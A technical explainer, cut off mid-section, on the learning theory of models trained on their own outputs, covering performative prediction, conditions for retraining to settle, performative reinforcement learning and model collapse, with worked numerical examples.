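# Learning-dynamics theory when a model trains on its own outputs

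## Why training on a model's own outputs needs different theory

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Learning theory is the mathematical study of where training ends up, how long it takes, and how well the trained network does on new examples. For most of the field's history, the data existed before training began. People collected labelled photographs or scraped text from the web, and training could not change the data.

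Large language models start out this way too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Developers then train it further on its own output. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The next batch of attempts therefore comes from a slightly different model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with training on pre-existing data and calls reinforcement learning "inherently circular".

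Safety researchers also want a theory of training on a model's own outputs. One way to argue that a model is safe is to show that its training data and procedure tend to produce safe behaviour. That argument has to cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, because reinforcement learning can undo or amplify what pretraining put in place. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for theory good enough to steer training while it runs. It lists reinforcement learning, where the data shift as the model improves, among the questions on which AISI knew of no prior work. This slightly overstates the gap, since statisticians have studied model-dependent data under another name since 2020, though mostly with models far simpler than a language model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI,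 Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes a related complaint that discussion of why some behaviours become more common during reinforcement learning still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

### What the theory delivers when the data stay fixed

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists the ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, an objective, a learning rule, and a set of samples from one unknown distribution. Training on a model's own outputs calls the last assumption into question. Let D be the distribution, and suppose each example z is drawn from it independently. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on z, and the expected loss F(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)] is its average over D. Two results follow, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) presents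 both.

The convergence result concerns stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient g of the loss on a sample and moves the parameters a small distance α against it. If the gradient of F does not change too abruptly (a constant L limits how fast), then each step satisfies

E[F(θₖ₊₁)] − F(θₖ) ≤ −α ∇F(θₖ)·E[g] + ½α²L E‖g‖².

Because the sample comes from D, the average of g is exactly ∇F. The first term on the right is then −α‖∇F‖², a guaranteed decrease, and the other term is the price of noise. Now add up the inequality over K steps. On the left, everything cancels except the final value of F minus the starting value, and F cannot fall below its minimum F_min. For small enough α, the average squared gradient along the run is therefore at most

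αLM + 2(F(θ₁) − F_min)/(Kα),

where M bounds the variance of g. Take L = M = 1, a step size of 0.01 and a starting loss 1 above the minimum. After 100,000 steps the bound is 0.010 + 0.002 = 0.012. So the run spends most of its time near stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. Whether those points are any good is a separate matter.

The other result limits the gap between training error and test error. For a single prediction rule chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality puts the gap below √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − η. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 1.4 percentage points. A trained network's rule depends on the data, so the full bound has to hold simultaneously for every rule the network could represent, and it includes an extra term that grows with the capacity of that family. Practitioners rarely compute such bounds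 and instead test on held-out data, which is more accurate but also assumes that the data come from the distribution the model will be used on.

### Which steps fail

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped the premise. Their motivating case is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest, and thereby raises the risk. In place of a fixed D they put a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results when the model has parameters θ. The expected loss becomes

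PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

which they call the performative risk. The parameters now appear twice, in the loss and in the data, and Perdomo and colleagues remark that this dependence "defeats traditional theory for risk minimization".

When a model trains on its own outputs, the standard convergence argument fails because it assumes that the average update points down the slope of one fixed function. Each batch also depends on all the earlier ones, but this alone causes little trouble. A footnote in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* points out that the convergence results still hold when samples depend on the past, provided that each average is conditional on that past.

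With samples from D(θₖ), the average of g is the gradient of the loss on D(θₖ). This loss function, Fₖ, changes at every step. Step k lowers Fₖ and the next step lowers Fₖ₊₁, so the terms in the sum no longer cancel. The change in the data between steps can raise the loss by more than the step lowered it. The proof could use PR as the fixed function throughout if the average update made a sufficiently acute angle with ∇PR, but this is not guaranteed because the update omits part of ∇PR.

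The test-error bound breaks in a different place. Suppose a developer samples n examples from D(θ) and trains new parameters θ′ on them. The model will then face D(θ′), and the gap splits in two:

loss on D(θ′) − training loss = [loss on D(θ) − training loss] + [loss on D(θ′) − loss on D(θ)].

The classical bounds still control the left-hand bracket within a single round, but more data does not reduce the right-hand one. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the update moves 30% of the probability from some outputs to others, the right-hand bracket can be as large as 0.3, regardless of the number of samples.

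### The loops in use

A language model with parameters θ gives each output y a probability π_θ(y | x) when the prompt is x. This distribution is called the policy. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training, or a whole trajectory of actions if the model is using tools. Data are on-policy if they come from the current model and off-policy if they come from an earlier or different one. A verifier is whatever is used to judge whether an output is good: a software test, an answer key, a reward model (a network trained to predict ratings), or the model itself.

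The simplest loop samples outputs, fits the model to all of them, and repeats. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it is the baseline for most of the theory.

In rejection sampling, the model produces several outputs per prompt, a verifier discards the failures, and training imitates the rest, so D(θ) is the policy restricted to outputs that pass. Developers can run this loop well before reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), the researchers generated several correct solutions to each question, using mathematician George Pólya's problem-solving approaches, and fine-tuned on them first. The questions can also come from the model. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop that starts from only topic descriptors: the model writes question-answer pairs, and one filter requires it to reproduce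 its answer in a fresh context and under a paraphrase. Both the prompts and the answers then depend on θ.

In reinforcement learning the verifier's score weights each rollout's contribution to the update. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the starting model, and measure the drift by the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts more probability where π_ref puts little. The order of the arguments matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

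In the slowest loop, people publish model outputs on the web, and later pretraining runs collect them along with human writing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) represents this as a mixture, with a fraction 1 − λ from a stable source and λ from the latest model. The distribution map fits this loop less neatly because the web keeps the outputs of older models. The basic framework has no memory, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, so the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first.

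### The two-part gradient

All of these loops can be compared through one calculation. Let p_θ(z) be the probability of z under D(θ), so that PR(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ). The product rule gives

∇PR = Σ p_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z).

Since ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇ln p_θ, both sums are averages over the model's own data:

∇PR = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ln p_θ(z)].

The first average, the loss part, is how the loss changes when the parameters change and the data stay fixed. The second, the data part, is how the loss changes because the data change. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derived this split for performative prediction and observed that gradient-based retraining follows only the loss part.

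A toy case shows how gradient descent can miss the minimum when it ignores the model's effect on its data. Let the loss be θz, where z has mean a₁θ + a₀. The performative risk is then a₁θ² + a₀θ, and its gradient is the sum of a loss part, a₁θ + a₀, and a data part, a₁θ. With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, descent on the loss part alone stops at θ = −0.5, where the risk is 0. The minimum is at θ = −0.25, where the risk is −0.0625.

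For a bank, the data part is hard to determine because nobody knows how customers would respond to a model the bank has not yet used. Izzo and colleagues had to estimate that response from earlier deployments. The data part is much easier to determine for a language model's rollouts, because the model supplies the probability of every output it samples.

Plain self-training nevertheless omits the data part, because the training code treats the sampled outputs as if they had come from outside the model. With the usual loss, −ln p_θ(z), the remaining loss part is −Σ p_θ(z) ∇ln p_θ(z) = −∇Σ p_θ(z), which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. On average, then, a model that trains on its own unfiltered outputs does not change. Hardt gets the same result for complete refitting in the population limit, the idealisation in which every round has unlimited data and an exact fit. Any change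 in practice must come from something else, such as finite samples, a filter or an imperfect fit.

Restoring the data part would make things worse here. With this loss, PR is the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety. A model minimises it by producing the same output every time, because it then predicts its own text perfectly. So it is right to follow the full gradient only if one actually wants a low loss on the model's own data.

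Policy-gradient reinforcement learning sits at the opposite end. It maximises the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] over rollouts y from the policy. A fixed reward function r does not contain θ, so the loss part vanishes and the whole gradient is

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇ln π_θ(y | x)].

A KL penalty doesn't change this. It adds a term in ln π_θ to the loss, but the loss part of that term's gradient is again an average of ∇ln π_θ over the model's own outputs, which is zero.

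Because the objective J is a fixed function and on-policy rollouts give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, the classical convergence theorem applies to policy-gradient training under the same conditions on smoothness and noise, even though the data shift at every step. The guarantee no longer holds if the rollouts are stale and the algorithm does not correct for it, or if the reward r changes along with the model, as when the model grades its own work. Even when the guarantee holds, it is only about stationary points, which can include very bad policies.

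### The two-answer example

We can compare these loops on a single prompt with two possible answers, one correct and one incorrect. The model gives the correct answer with probability p, initially 0.2. Its only parameter is the log-odds θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which starts at −1.39.

As θ increases, ln p changes at the rate 1 − p and ln(1 − p) at the rate −p. If a fraction q of the training answers are correct, imitating all of them changes θ by an average of q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p per unit of step size. With a fixed data set, q is constant and p moves until it equals q, but when the model produces the data, q depends on p.

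| Training signal | Correct share q at the start | Average push on θ at p = 0.2 | Where p heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, half of it correct | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| The model's own outputs, unfiltered | 0.2 | 0 | stays where it is |
| An equal mix of that fixed data and own outputs | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Own outputs that pass a perfect verifier | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, reward 1 if correct and 0 if not | not applicable | 0.16 | 1 |

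The policy-gradient figure is p × 1 × (1 − p), since only correct rollouts earn a reward. This equals the rejection-sampling figure multiplied by the pass rate, 0.8 × 0.2. Both methods push the model in the same direction, but the policy gradient's push weakens as correct answers become rare. At p = 0.001, its push is about 0.001, while rejection sampling's is still 0.999 once it finds a correct answer, which takes about a thousand rollouts.

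## Testing whether repeated retraining settles down

Repeated retraining means fitting a model to the data its predecessor produced or influenced, then doing so again. If the current parameters are θₜ, the next ones are

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the φ that minimises E[ℓ(z; φ)] for data z from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues built their theory around this loop. They call a model with G(θ) = θ a performatively stable point. Such a model is already the best fit to the data it induces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An analyst wants to know whether the loop reaches a stable point and whether the model at that point is good.

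### When each round brings models closer together

The answer depends on three constants.

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. It is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models.
- Smoothness, L, now limits how fast the gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) changes per unit of z as well as per unit of θ.
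- Strong convexity, m, is a minimum amount of upward curvature in the loss. It implies (∇ℓ(z; a) − ∇ℓ(z; b))·(a − b) ≥ m‖a − b‖² for any parameters a and b.

Let θ and θ′ be two models, and let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from them. Let F be the expected loss on D(θ) and F′ the expected loss on D(θ′). For simplicity, assume the gradient is zero at both minima, so ∇F(a) = 0 and ∇F′(b) = 0.

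Strong convexity of F gives −∇F(b)·(a − b) ≥ m‖a − b‖², because ∇F(a) has dropped out. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the lengths, so

‖∇F(b)‖ ≥ m‖a − b‖.

The same gradient also has an upper limit. Since ∇F′(b) = 0, ∇F(b) equals ∇F(b) − ∇F′(b), which is the difference between the average of ∇ℓ(z; b) on one data distribution and its average on the other. The data differ by an average distance of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of distance changes the gradient by at most L. Therefore

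‖∇F(b)‖ ≤ εL‖θ − θ′‖.

Putting the two together,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εL/m.

If ρ is below 1, each round shrinks the distance between any two models, and there is exactly one stable point. After t rounds, the distance to that point is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. Cutting the distance to 1% of its starting value takes at most 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 44 at ρ = 0.9 and 459 at ρ = 0.99.

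Each of the conditions is needed. With the squared loss (z − θ)² and data that always equal z = 1 + εθ, L = m, so ρ = ε, and each round of retraining moves θ to 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, θ converges to 2. If ε = 1, θ increases by 1 every round and there is no stable point. If ε > 1, there is a stable point at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining moves θ away from it.

Without strong convexity, even tiny feedback can prevent convergence. Suppose the loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the model generates data z = εθ. Retraining on data from any positive θ gives −1, and from any negative θ gives +1, so for any ε > 0, the loop alternates between −1 and +1 forever.

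Retraining can also fail to settle when the data change abruptly with θ. If z = 1 when θ is below ½ and z = 0 otherwise, no θ is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff, as when schools help only students with a low predicted chance of graduating. A language model that always outputs its most probable token has the same problem, since a tiny change in the parameters can change which token that is. Sampling randomly from the policy avoids this problem.

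### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively optimal model minimises the performative risk, which accounts for the model's own effect on the data, whereas a stable model only does as well as possible on the data it already has.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + bx + εθx, and the model predicts ½ + θx. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = b/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = b/(1 − 2ε). Take b = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. When x = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 64.3%, which is how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Despite this overconfidence, the optimal model has lower risk (0.2250 against 0.2296) because its more extreme predictions make the coin more biased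 and therefore easier to predict.

Stable points and optima are close together when feedback is weak. If the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the data, the distance between them is at most 2Kε/m. But the optimum isn't always what a developer should want. For plain self-training, as shown earlier, it is a model that gives the same output every time.

### Retraining from samples

The results so far are for the population limit. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) instead analysed two versions of stochastic gradient descent. "Greedy deploy" takes one sample, updates the parameters and releases the new model at once, which resembles self-training that draws a fresh batch for every update. "Lazy deploy" makes many updates on samples from one released model before it releases the next, as rejection sampling in large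 rounds roughly does.

Both methods converge when ρ is below 1. For greedy deployment, the bound on the squared error after k updates falls roughly as 1/((m − εL)²k). On fixed data it would fall as 1/(m²k), so feedback in effect reduces the curvature from m to m − εL. With m = 1 and εL = 0.9, reaching the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples as on fixed data.

Lazy deployment, which trains longer between releases, approximates exact retraining. It needs fewer releases than greedy deployment but more samples. In simulations where the model estimated a mean that shifted in response to its estimate, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Lazy deployment also did much better in a credit-scoring simulation whose sensitivity was far beyond the range covered by the proofs. If a retraining loop looks unstable, it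 is therefore reasonable to try training longer between releases before trying anything more elaborate.

A better algorithm probably won't remove the need for extra samples near the threshold. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies models that output a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It measures sensitivity, s, by the largest change in the probability of any event. As s approaches 1, the number of samples needed for a guarantee at the stable point grows as 1/(1 − s)², so it is 4 times as large at s = 0.5 as at s = 0, and 100 times as large at s = 0.9. When s is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee the 90% in every such environment unless it sometimes returns the set of all possible labels, which is useless.

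The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. When the model gives label 1 a probability p, the next data contain label 1 with probability p + 0.01 in one environment and p − 0.01 in the other, kept between 0.01 and 0.99 (the proof allows any small number in place of 0.01). Starting from 0.5, exact retraining reaches 0.99 in the first environment and 0.01 in the second after 49 rounds, and stays there. A sample of 625 outputs at p = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.02, as large as the whole difference between the environments. Training a model on its own outputs through a slightly biased filter has the same structure, so a single round can look harmless without showing where retraining will end.

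To separate drift from noise, an analyst needs error bars that account for the feedback. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives them for each round of retraining when feedback is weak. The variance in each round includes variance carried over from all earlier rounds.

### Strong feedback and the search for a single stable model

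When ρ exceeds 1, retraining may diverge, but another method might still find a stable point. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is in general PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them.

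The problem becomes hard just above the threshold. For an accuracy of 0.001, in the units of their stability definition, it is already hard when ρ is about 1.07. Their construction takes any map T whose fixed points are hard to find and sets the data to z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ small. The best fit to z is z itself, so each round of retraining barely changes the model, and the sensitivity is only slightly above 1. But the stable points are exactly the fixed points of T. Small changes between rounds are therefore poor evidence that a stable model is nearby.

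The problem remains hard even with squared loss and data that depend affinely on the model, provided the parameters must stay inside a box. Without the box, the problem reduces to solving a set of linear equations. The hardness result covers the worst case for problems with many parameters, so it doesn't imply that a typical training loop is intractable.

A developer could force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases m. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable points, as it does in the two-answer example below.

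### Settling for a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness by relaxing the goal from a single stable model to a stable mixture, a collection of models from which the developer picks one at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture induces.

Their method comes from online learning, where an algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss over a long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If such an algorithm produces models θ₁ to θ_T, and each model's loss is measured on data from its own D(θₜ), then the uniform mixture of those models is stable up to the average regret. This follows almost by definition, because regret and stability both compare the models used with one alternative on the same data. The distribution map can be anything, even discontinuous.

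The data that jump from 1 to 0 at θ = ½ make a good test because no single model is stable there. A developer who refits only to the latest data gets 0, 1, 0, 1 and has a loss of 1 every round, while a constant θ = ½ would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data. Refitting to all the data collected so far instead gives a running average that approaches ½. Its loss approaches 0.25, and the mixture of these models becomes nearly stable.

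Reaching stability can take too many releases. With convex losses, the gap from stability after T releases shrinks as 1/√T, so an accuracy of 0.001 could take on the order of a million models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this to roughly d ln(1/τ) models for d parameters and accuracy τ, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For ten parameters and τ = 0.001, that is about 70. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. A network with a billion parameters would still need billions of releases, so the method is useful for small predictors but not for language models.

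If ρ is at most 1, the average of the parameters in the mixture the algorithm finds is a stable model. This includes the borderline case ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. When ρ is above 1, the stability result applies only to the mixture and implies little about the last model produced, which is usually the one a developer wants to release. The usual no-regret guarantees also require convex losses.

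### When the environment reacts as well

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy affects which situations arise, but the rules of the environment stay the same. Those rules can change if users adapt to an assistant, other agents learn to exploit it, or the developer retrains the reward model on the assistant's outputs. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the rewards and the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another) depend on the policy. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces.

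The analysis uses the occupancy d(s, a), the share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is proportional to Σ d(s, a) r(s, a). This is linear in d and has no curvature, so retraining can flip back and forth as it did with the loss zθ. Subtracting (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)² adds curvature. A change in the transition probabilities also changes which occupancies are possible, so the proof uses the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which the constraints become variables. If the penalty is large enough and the environment's reaction is limited, repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem.

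*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the original analysis to environments that adjust over several rounds instead of all at once. The original bounds also grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for text, where every possible beginning of a document is a state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal, 2024) replaces that number with the number of features that describe the states, but assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in those features.

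For prediction, mixtures remove the need for limits on the environment's reaction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that they do so only in part for reinforcement learning. A mixture is locally stable if no small change to its policies would help, and such a mixture can be reached however the environment reacts. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better, and in some environments no mixture comes close to this. The two notions differ in how they weight mistakes. Local stability weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, so a bad choice in a rarely visited state hardly matters, even if a different policy would visit that state all the time.

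If transition probabilities vary by at most a small amount across policies, Mandal's algorithm comes within a bounded gap of global stability. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts 10% less than the one before) and a variation of 0.01, the upper bound on this gap is about 9, ignoring constants, while the total reward cannot exceed 10. The corresponding lower bound is only about 0.09, so the actual gap in this case is unclear.

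These results matter for language-model agents that act among people or other agents. A coding model that trains against a fixed set of tests does not change the tests, so ordinary policy-gradient theory applies to it.

### Hardt's stable-signal result

The hardness results allow the data to respond in almost any way. Hardt assumes a specific response and gets a much more detailed answer. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The average outcome for input x is then

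αf*(x) + βf(x),

where f is the deployed model's prediction, β is the strength of its influence, and f* is a fixed signal such as the video's quality.

The developer retrains with squared loss and a ridge penalty δ, which discourages large predictions. If the average outcome at x is c, the new prediction a minimises (a − c)² + δa², so a = c/(1 + δ). This gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

It makes no difference how the model changes the frequency of each input, as long as every input keeps turning up and the model can fit each one separately. The fixed point is

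f_δ = αf*/(1 + δ − β),

and subtracting it from both sides shows that every round multiplies the error fₜ − f_δ by β/(1 + δ).

If quality contributes 10% (α = 0.1) and the model's influence 90% (β = 0.9), with no penalty, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and the predictions converge to exactly f*. If α stays at 0.1 but β rises to 2, the error doubles each round without a penalty. Starting from zero, the predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 times f*, and they keep growing without limit. With a penalty of δ = 4, the error shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size each round, and the predictions settle at 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033 times f*. These predictions put the videos in the correct order but are 30 times too small.

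Without the penalty, the problem also has a stable point here, at 0.1/(1 − 2) = −0.1 times f*. A model that predicted this would be perfectly consistent with its data but would rank the videos backwards. The penalty helps here because it leads retraining to a different point.

Hardt's result is consistent with the contraction condition. For this loss, the penalty raises the curvature from 2 to 2(1 + δ), so ρ is β/(1 + δ) if L refers only to changes in the data. Hardt adds an account of where the loop settles.

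Three successive models are enough to measure the feedback, β. For example, if f₀ = 0 and δ = 4, and the next two models are 0.02f* and 0.028f*, then the successive changes are 0.02f* and 0.008f*. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.4, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives β = 2. For whole functions, the ratio is the inner product of the two changes divided by the squared length of the earlier one. The developer can then compute αf* without waiting for convergence. This method fails if the feedback or the signal changes over time.

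The claim about direction also requires β to be the same for every input. If β varies, retraining still converges as long as |β(x)| stays safely below 1 + δ everywhere, but the limit is αf*(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)), which can rank items in the wrong order. Suppose one video has a signal αf* of 0.10 and no feedback (β = 0), while another has a signal of 0.08 and β = 2. With δ = 4, the first settles at 0.020 and the second at 0.027, so the worse video ranks higher.

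Sometimes only the ranking matters, and the developer can rescale the predictions to length 1 after every round instead of penalising them. Let φₜ be the angle between the predictions and f*. For any α above 0 and any β that is not negative,

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2),

unless the predictions start out pointing exactly the wrong way. So arbitrarily strong positive feedback cannot prevent convergence, though it does slow it down. With α = 0.1 and β = 2 the factor is 0.952, and going from 90 degrees to 10 degrees takes about 50 rounds.

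Feedback can also be negative. If drivers avoid a road whenever the model predicts that it will be fast, β might be −2, and full retraining without a penalty then overshoots by more each round. Hardt's analysis of stochastic gradient steps requires only β < 1 + δ, so small steps still converge. This reverses the earlier advice about longer rounds, so an analyst should find out the sign of the feedback, as well as its strength, before choosing how often to resample.

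### How far this carries over to language models

A language model's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. The loss therefore has several equally good minima, which strong convexity rules out. When m is zero or negative, the bound on ρ is useless. Weight decay, a ridge penalty on the parameters, adds some curvature, but to make the loss strongly convex it would have to outweigh the loss's most negative curvature. A penalty that strong would probably destroy much of what the model had learned.

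A related problem is that sensitivity per unit of parameter change has no clear meaning for a large network, because distance between parameters is a poor guide to distance between outputs. The swap can move the parameters a long way without changing any output, and a small change in another direction can alter the model's behaviour a great deal. Anagnostides and colleagues use a weaker notion of stability for non-convex losses, which requires only that no small change in the parameters would reduce the loss on the current data. This notion makes sense for a network, but a poor local solution can also satisfy it.

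Even where every constant is available, plain self-training falls exactly on the threshold. In the two-answer example, z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The derivative of the probability p with respect to the log-odds θ is p(1 − p), so the local sensitivity at p = 0.2 is 0.16. The gradient of the loss is p − z, which changes by 1 per unit of z, and the curvature is also p(1 − p) = 0.16. The ratio is therefore 0.16 × 1/0.16 = 1, and it is 1 at every other p too. The contraction argument can't be used to predict where the loop goes, because an exact refit leaves p unchanged.

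Adding a penalty of 0.25θ² makes the curvature at least 0.5. The sensitivity is never more than 0.25, so ρ is at most 0.5. The model's probability of answering correctly goes from 0.20 to 0.40 to 0.47 and on towards 0.5. The loop is now stable, but the penalty alone determines the stable point, because it pulls the log-odds towards zero and no outside signal pulls them elsewhere. A penalty on distance from the starting log-odds would have kept p at 0.2. Proof that a penalised loop converges is therefore not evidence that it converges to anything useful.

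Hardt's approach is a better fit because it tracks predictions instead of parameters. It also covers the softmax function, which turns a model's scores (logits) into next-token probabilities. If the logits of the training data are a fixed part plus a linear function of the model's logits, exact retraining follows the same kind of recursion. Sampling temperature is a simple case. A temperature of 0.8 divides the logits by 0.8, so refitting to the samples multiplies them by 1.25 each round. In the two-answer example, the log-odds go from −1.39 to −4.23 in five rounds, and p falls from 0.2 to 0.014. At a temperature of 1.25, the multiplier is 0.8 and p drifts towards 0.5. The temperature therefore determines whether the model's predictions sharpen or flatten in a closed loop.

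This still assumes that the model fits the data exactly and that its prediction for each context can change independently. A real network shares its parameters across contexts, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. The recursion describes how the data push each prediction, but the network's actual predictions may change differently.

An analyst can still use the recursion as a measurement by recording the model's logits on a fixed set of prompts after each of three rounds and computing the ratio of successive changes. In the example with temperature 0.8, the log-odds first change by 0.35 and then by 0.43. The ratio of 1.25 shows that the changes are growing while p is still above 0.1. A ratio below 1 is weaker evidence of convergence, because it averages over many prompts and a small group of them may be diverging.

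Noise can also distort the ratio. If the true multiplier is b and the run has already settled, so that only sampling noise still moves the model, the formula gives −(1 − b)/2 on average, or −0.3 when b is 0.4. The measurement is informative only while the changes between rounds are clearly larger than the differences between two models trained on separate fresh samples from the same model.

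## Working out how much real data a self-training loop needs

Plain self-training leaves a model unchanged in the population limit, so any damage in practice must come from finite samples or imperfect fitting. This damage, called model collapse, is a loss of quality or diversity over successive rounds of training on model-generated data. An analyst can estimate how fast it happens and how much real data would stop it.

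### How resampling removes diversity

Suppose a model gives output i the probability pᵢ. Draw n outputs from it, and let the next model's probabilities be the frequencies in that sample. A convenient measure of diversity is the chance that two independent outputs differ,

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

The new frequency of output i has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so its square is on average pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Adding this up over all outputs, Σ pᵢ² rises by H/n, and therefore

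E[Hₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) Hₜ.

With n = 1,000, average diversity halves in about 693 rounds. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, in which gene variants disappear from a small population by chance.

In the two-answer example, the average of p over many runs stays at 0.2, but p drifts in individual runs. With 1,000 samples per round, the standard deviation of p is 0.013 after one round and 0.12 after 100. Every run eventually reaches a model that always gives the same answer, which is correct in 20% of runs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that the process ends with a single output, and each output's chance of being the one that remains is its original probability.

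A model trained on its own outputs loses rare outputs first, because a finite sample often misses them. A sample of 1,000 misses an output of probability 1 in 1,000 about 37% of the time, and one of probability 1 in 10,000 about 90% of the time. A model that only counts frequencies can never produce a missed output again. A neural network usually gives some probability to outputs it has not seen, so the loss is less permanent than for a model that counts frequencies.

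The right value of n for a language model isn't obvious. If the model learned each prompt separately, n would be the number of outputs per prompt. With four outputs, diversity would fall by a quarter every round. In practice, training on one prompt also changes the model's outputs for other prompts, so the effective n is probably larger.

A Gaussian (a bell curve) behaves similarly when each round refits its mean and variance to n samples. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* that its expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically, and more slowly for larger n. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. These results are compatible because a few extreme runs dominate the average distance.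 In almost every run, the mean's steps shrink along with the variance, and the mean settles at some value.

Biased sampling is often a bigger problem than finite sample size. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that developers usually sample closer to a model's most likely outputs because these look better. If each round draws from a Gaussian with 90% of the fitted variance, the variance halves in under seven rounds, however large the sample. An analyst should therefore check the sampling settings before the sample size.

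Shumailov and colleagues attribute imperfect fitting to two sources. First, the model family may be unable to represent the real data. On its own, this does damage only once, because the next model can represent its predecessor exactly. Second, the learning procedure introduces errors, which can recur in every round. If each round shifts 0.5% of the probability in the same direction, 20 rounds shift 10%.

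### Adding real data each round

Let P* be the real distribution of the next token in some context, and Pₜ the model's distribution after t rounds. In Hardt's mixture of fresh real data and the latest model's outputs, let λₜ be the share of model outputs in round t. An exact fit reproduces the mixture, so

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λₜ(Pₜ − P*).

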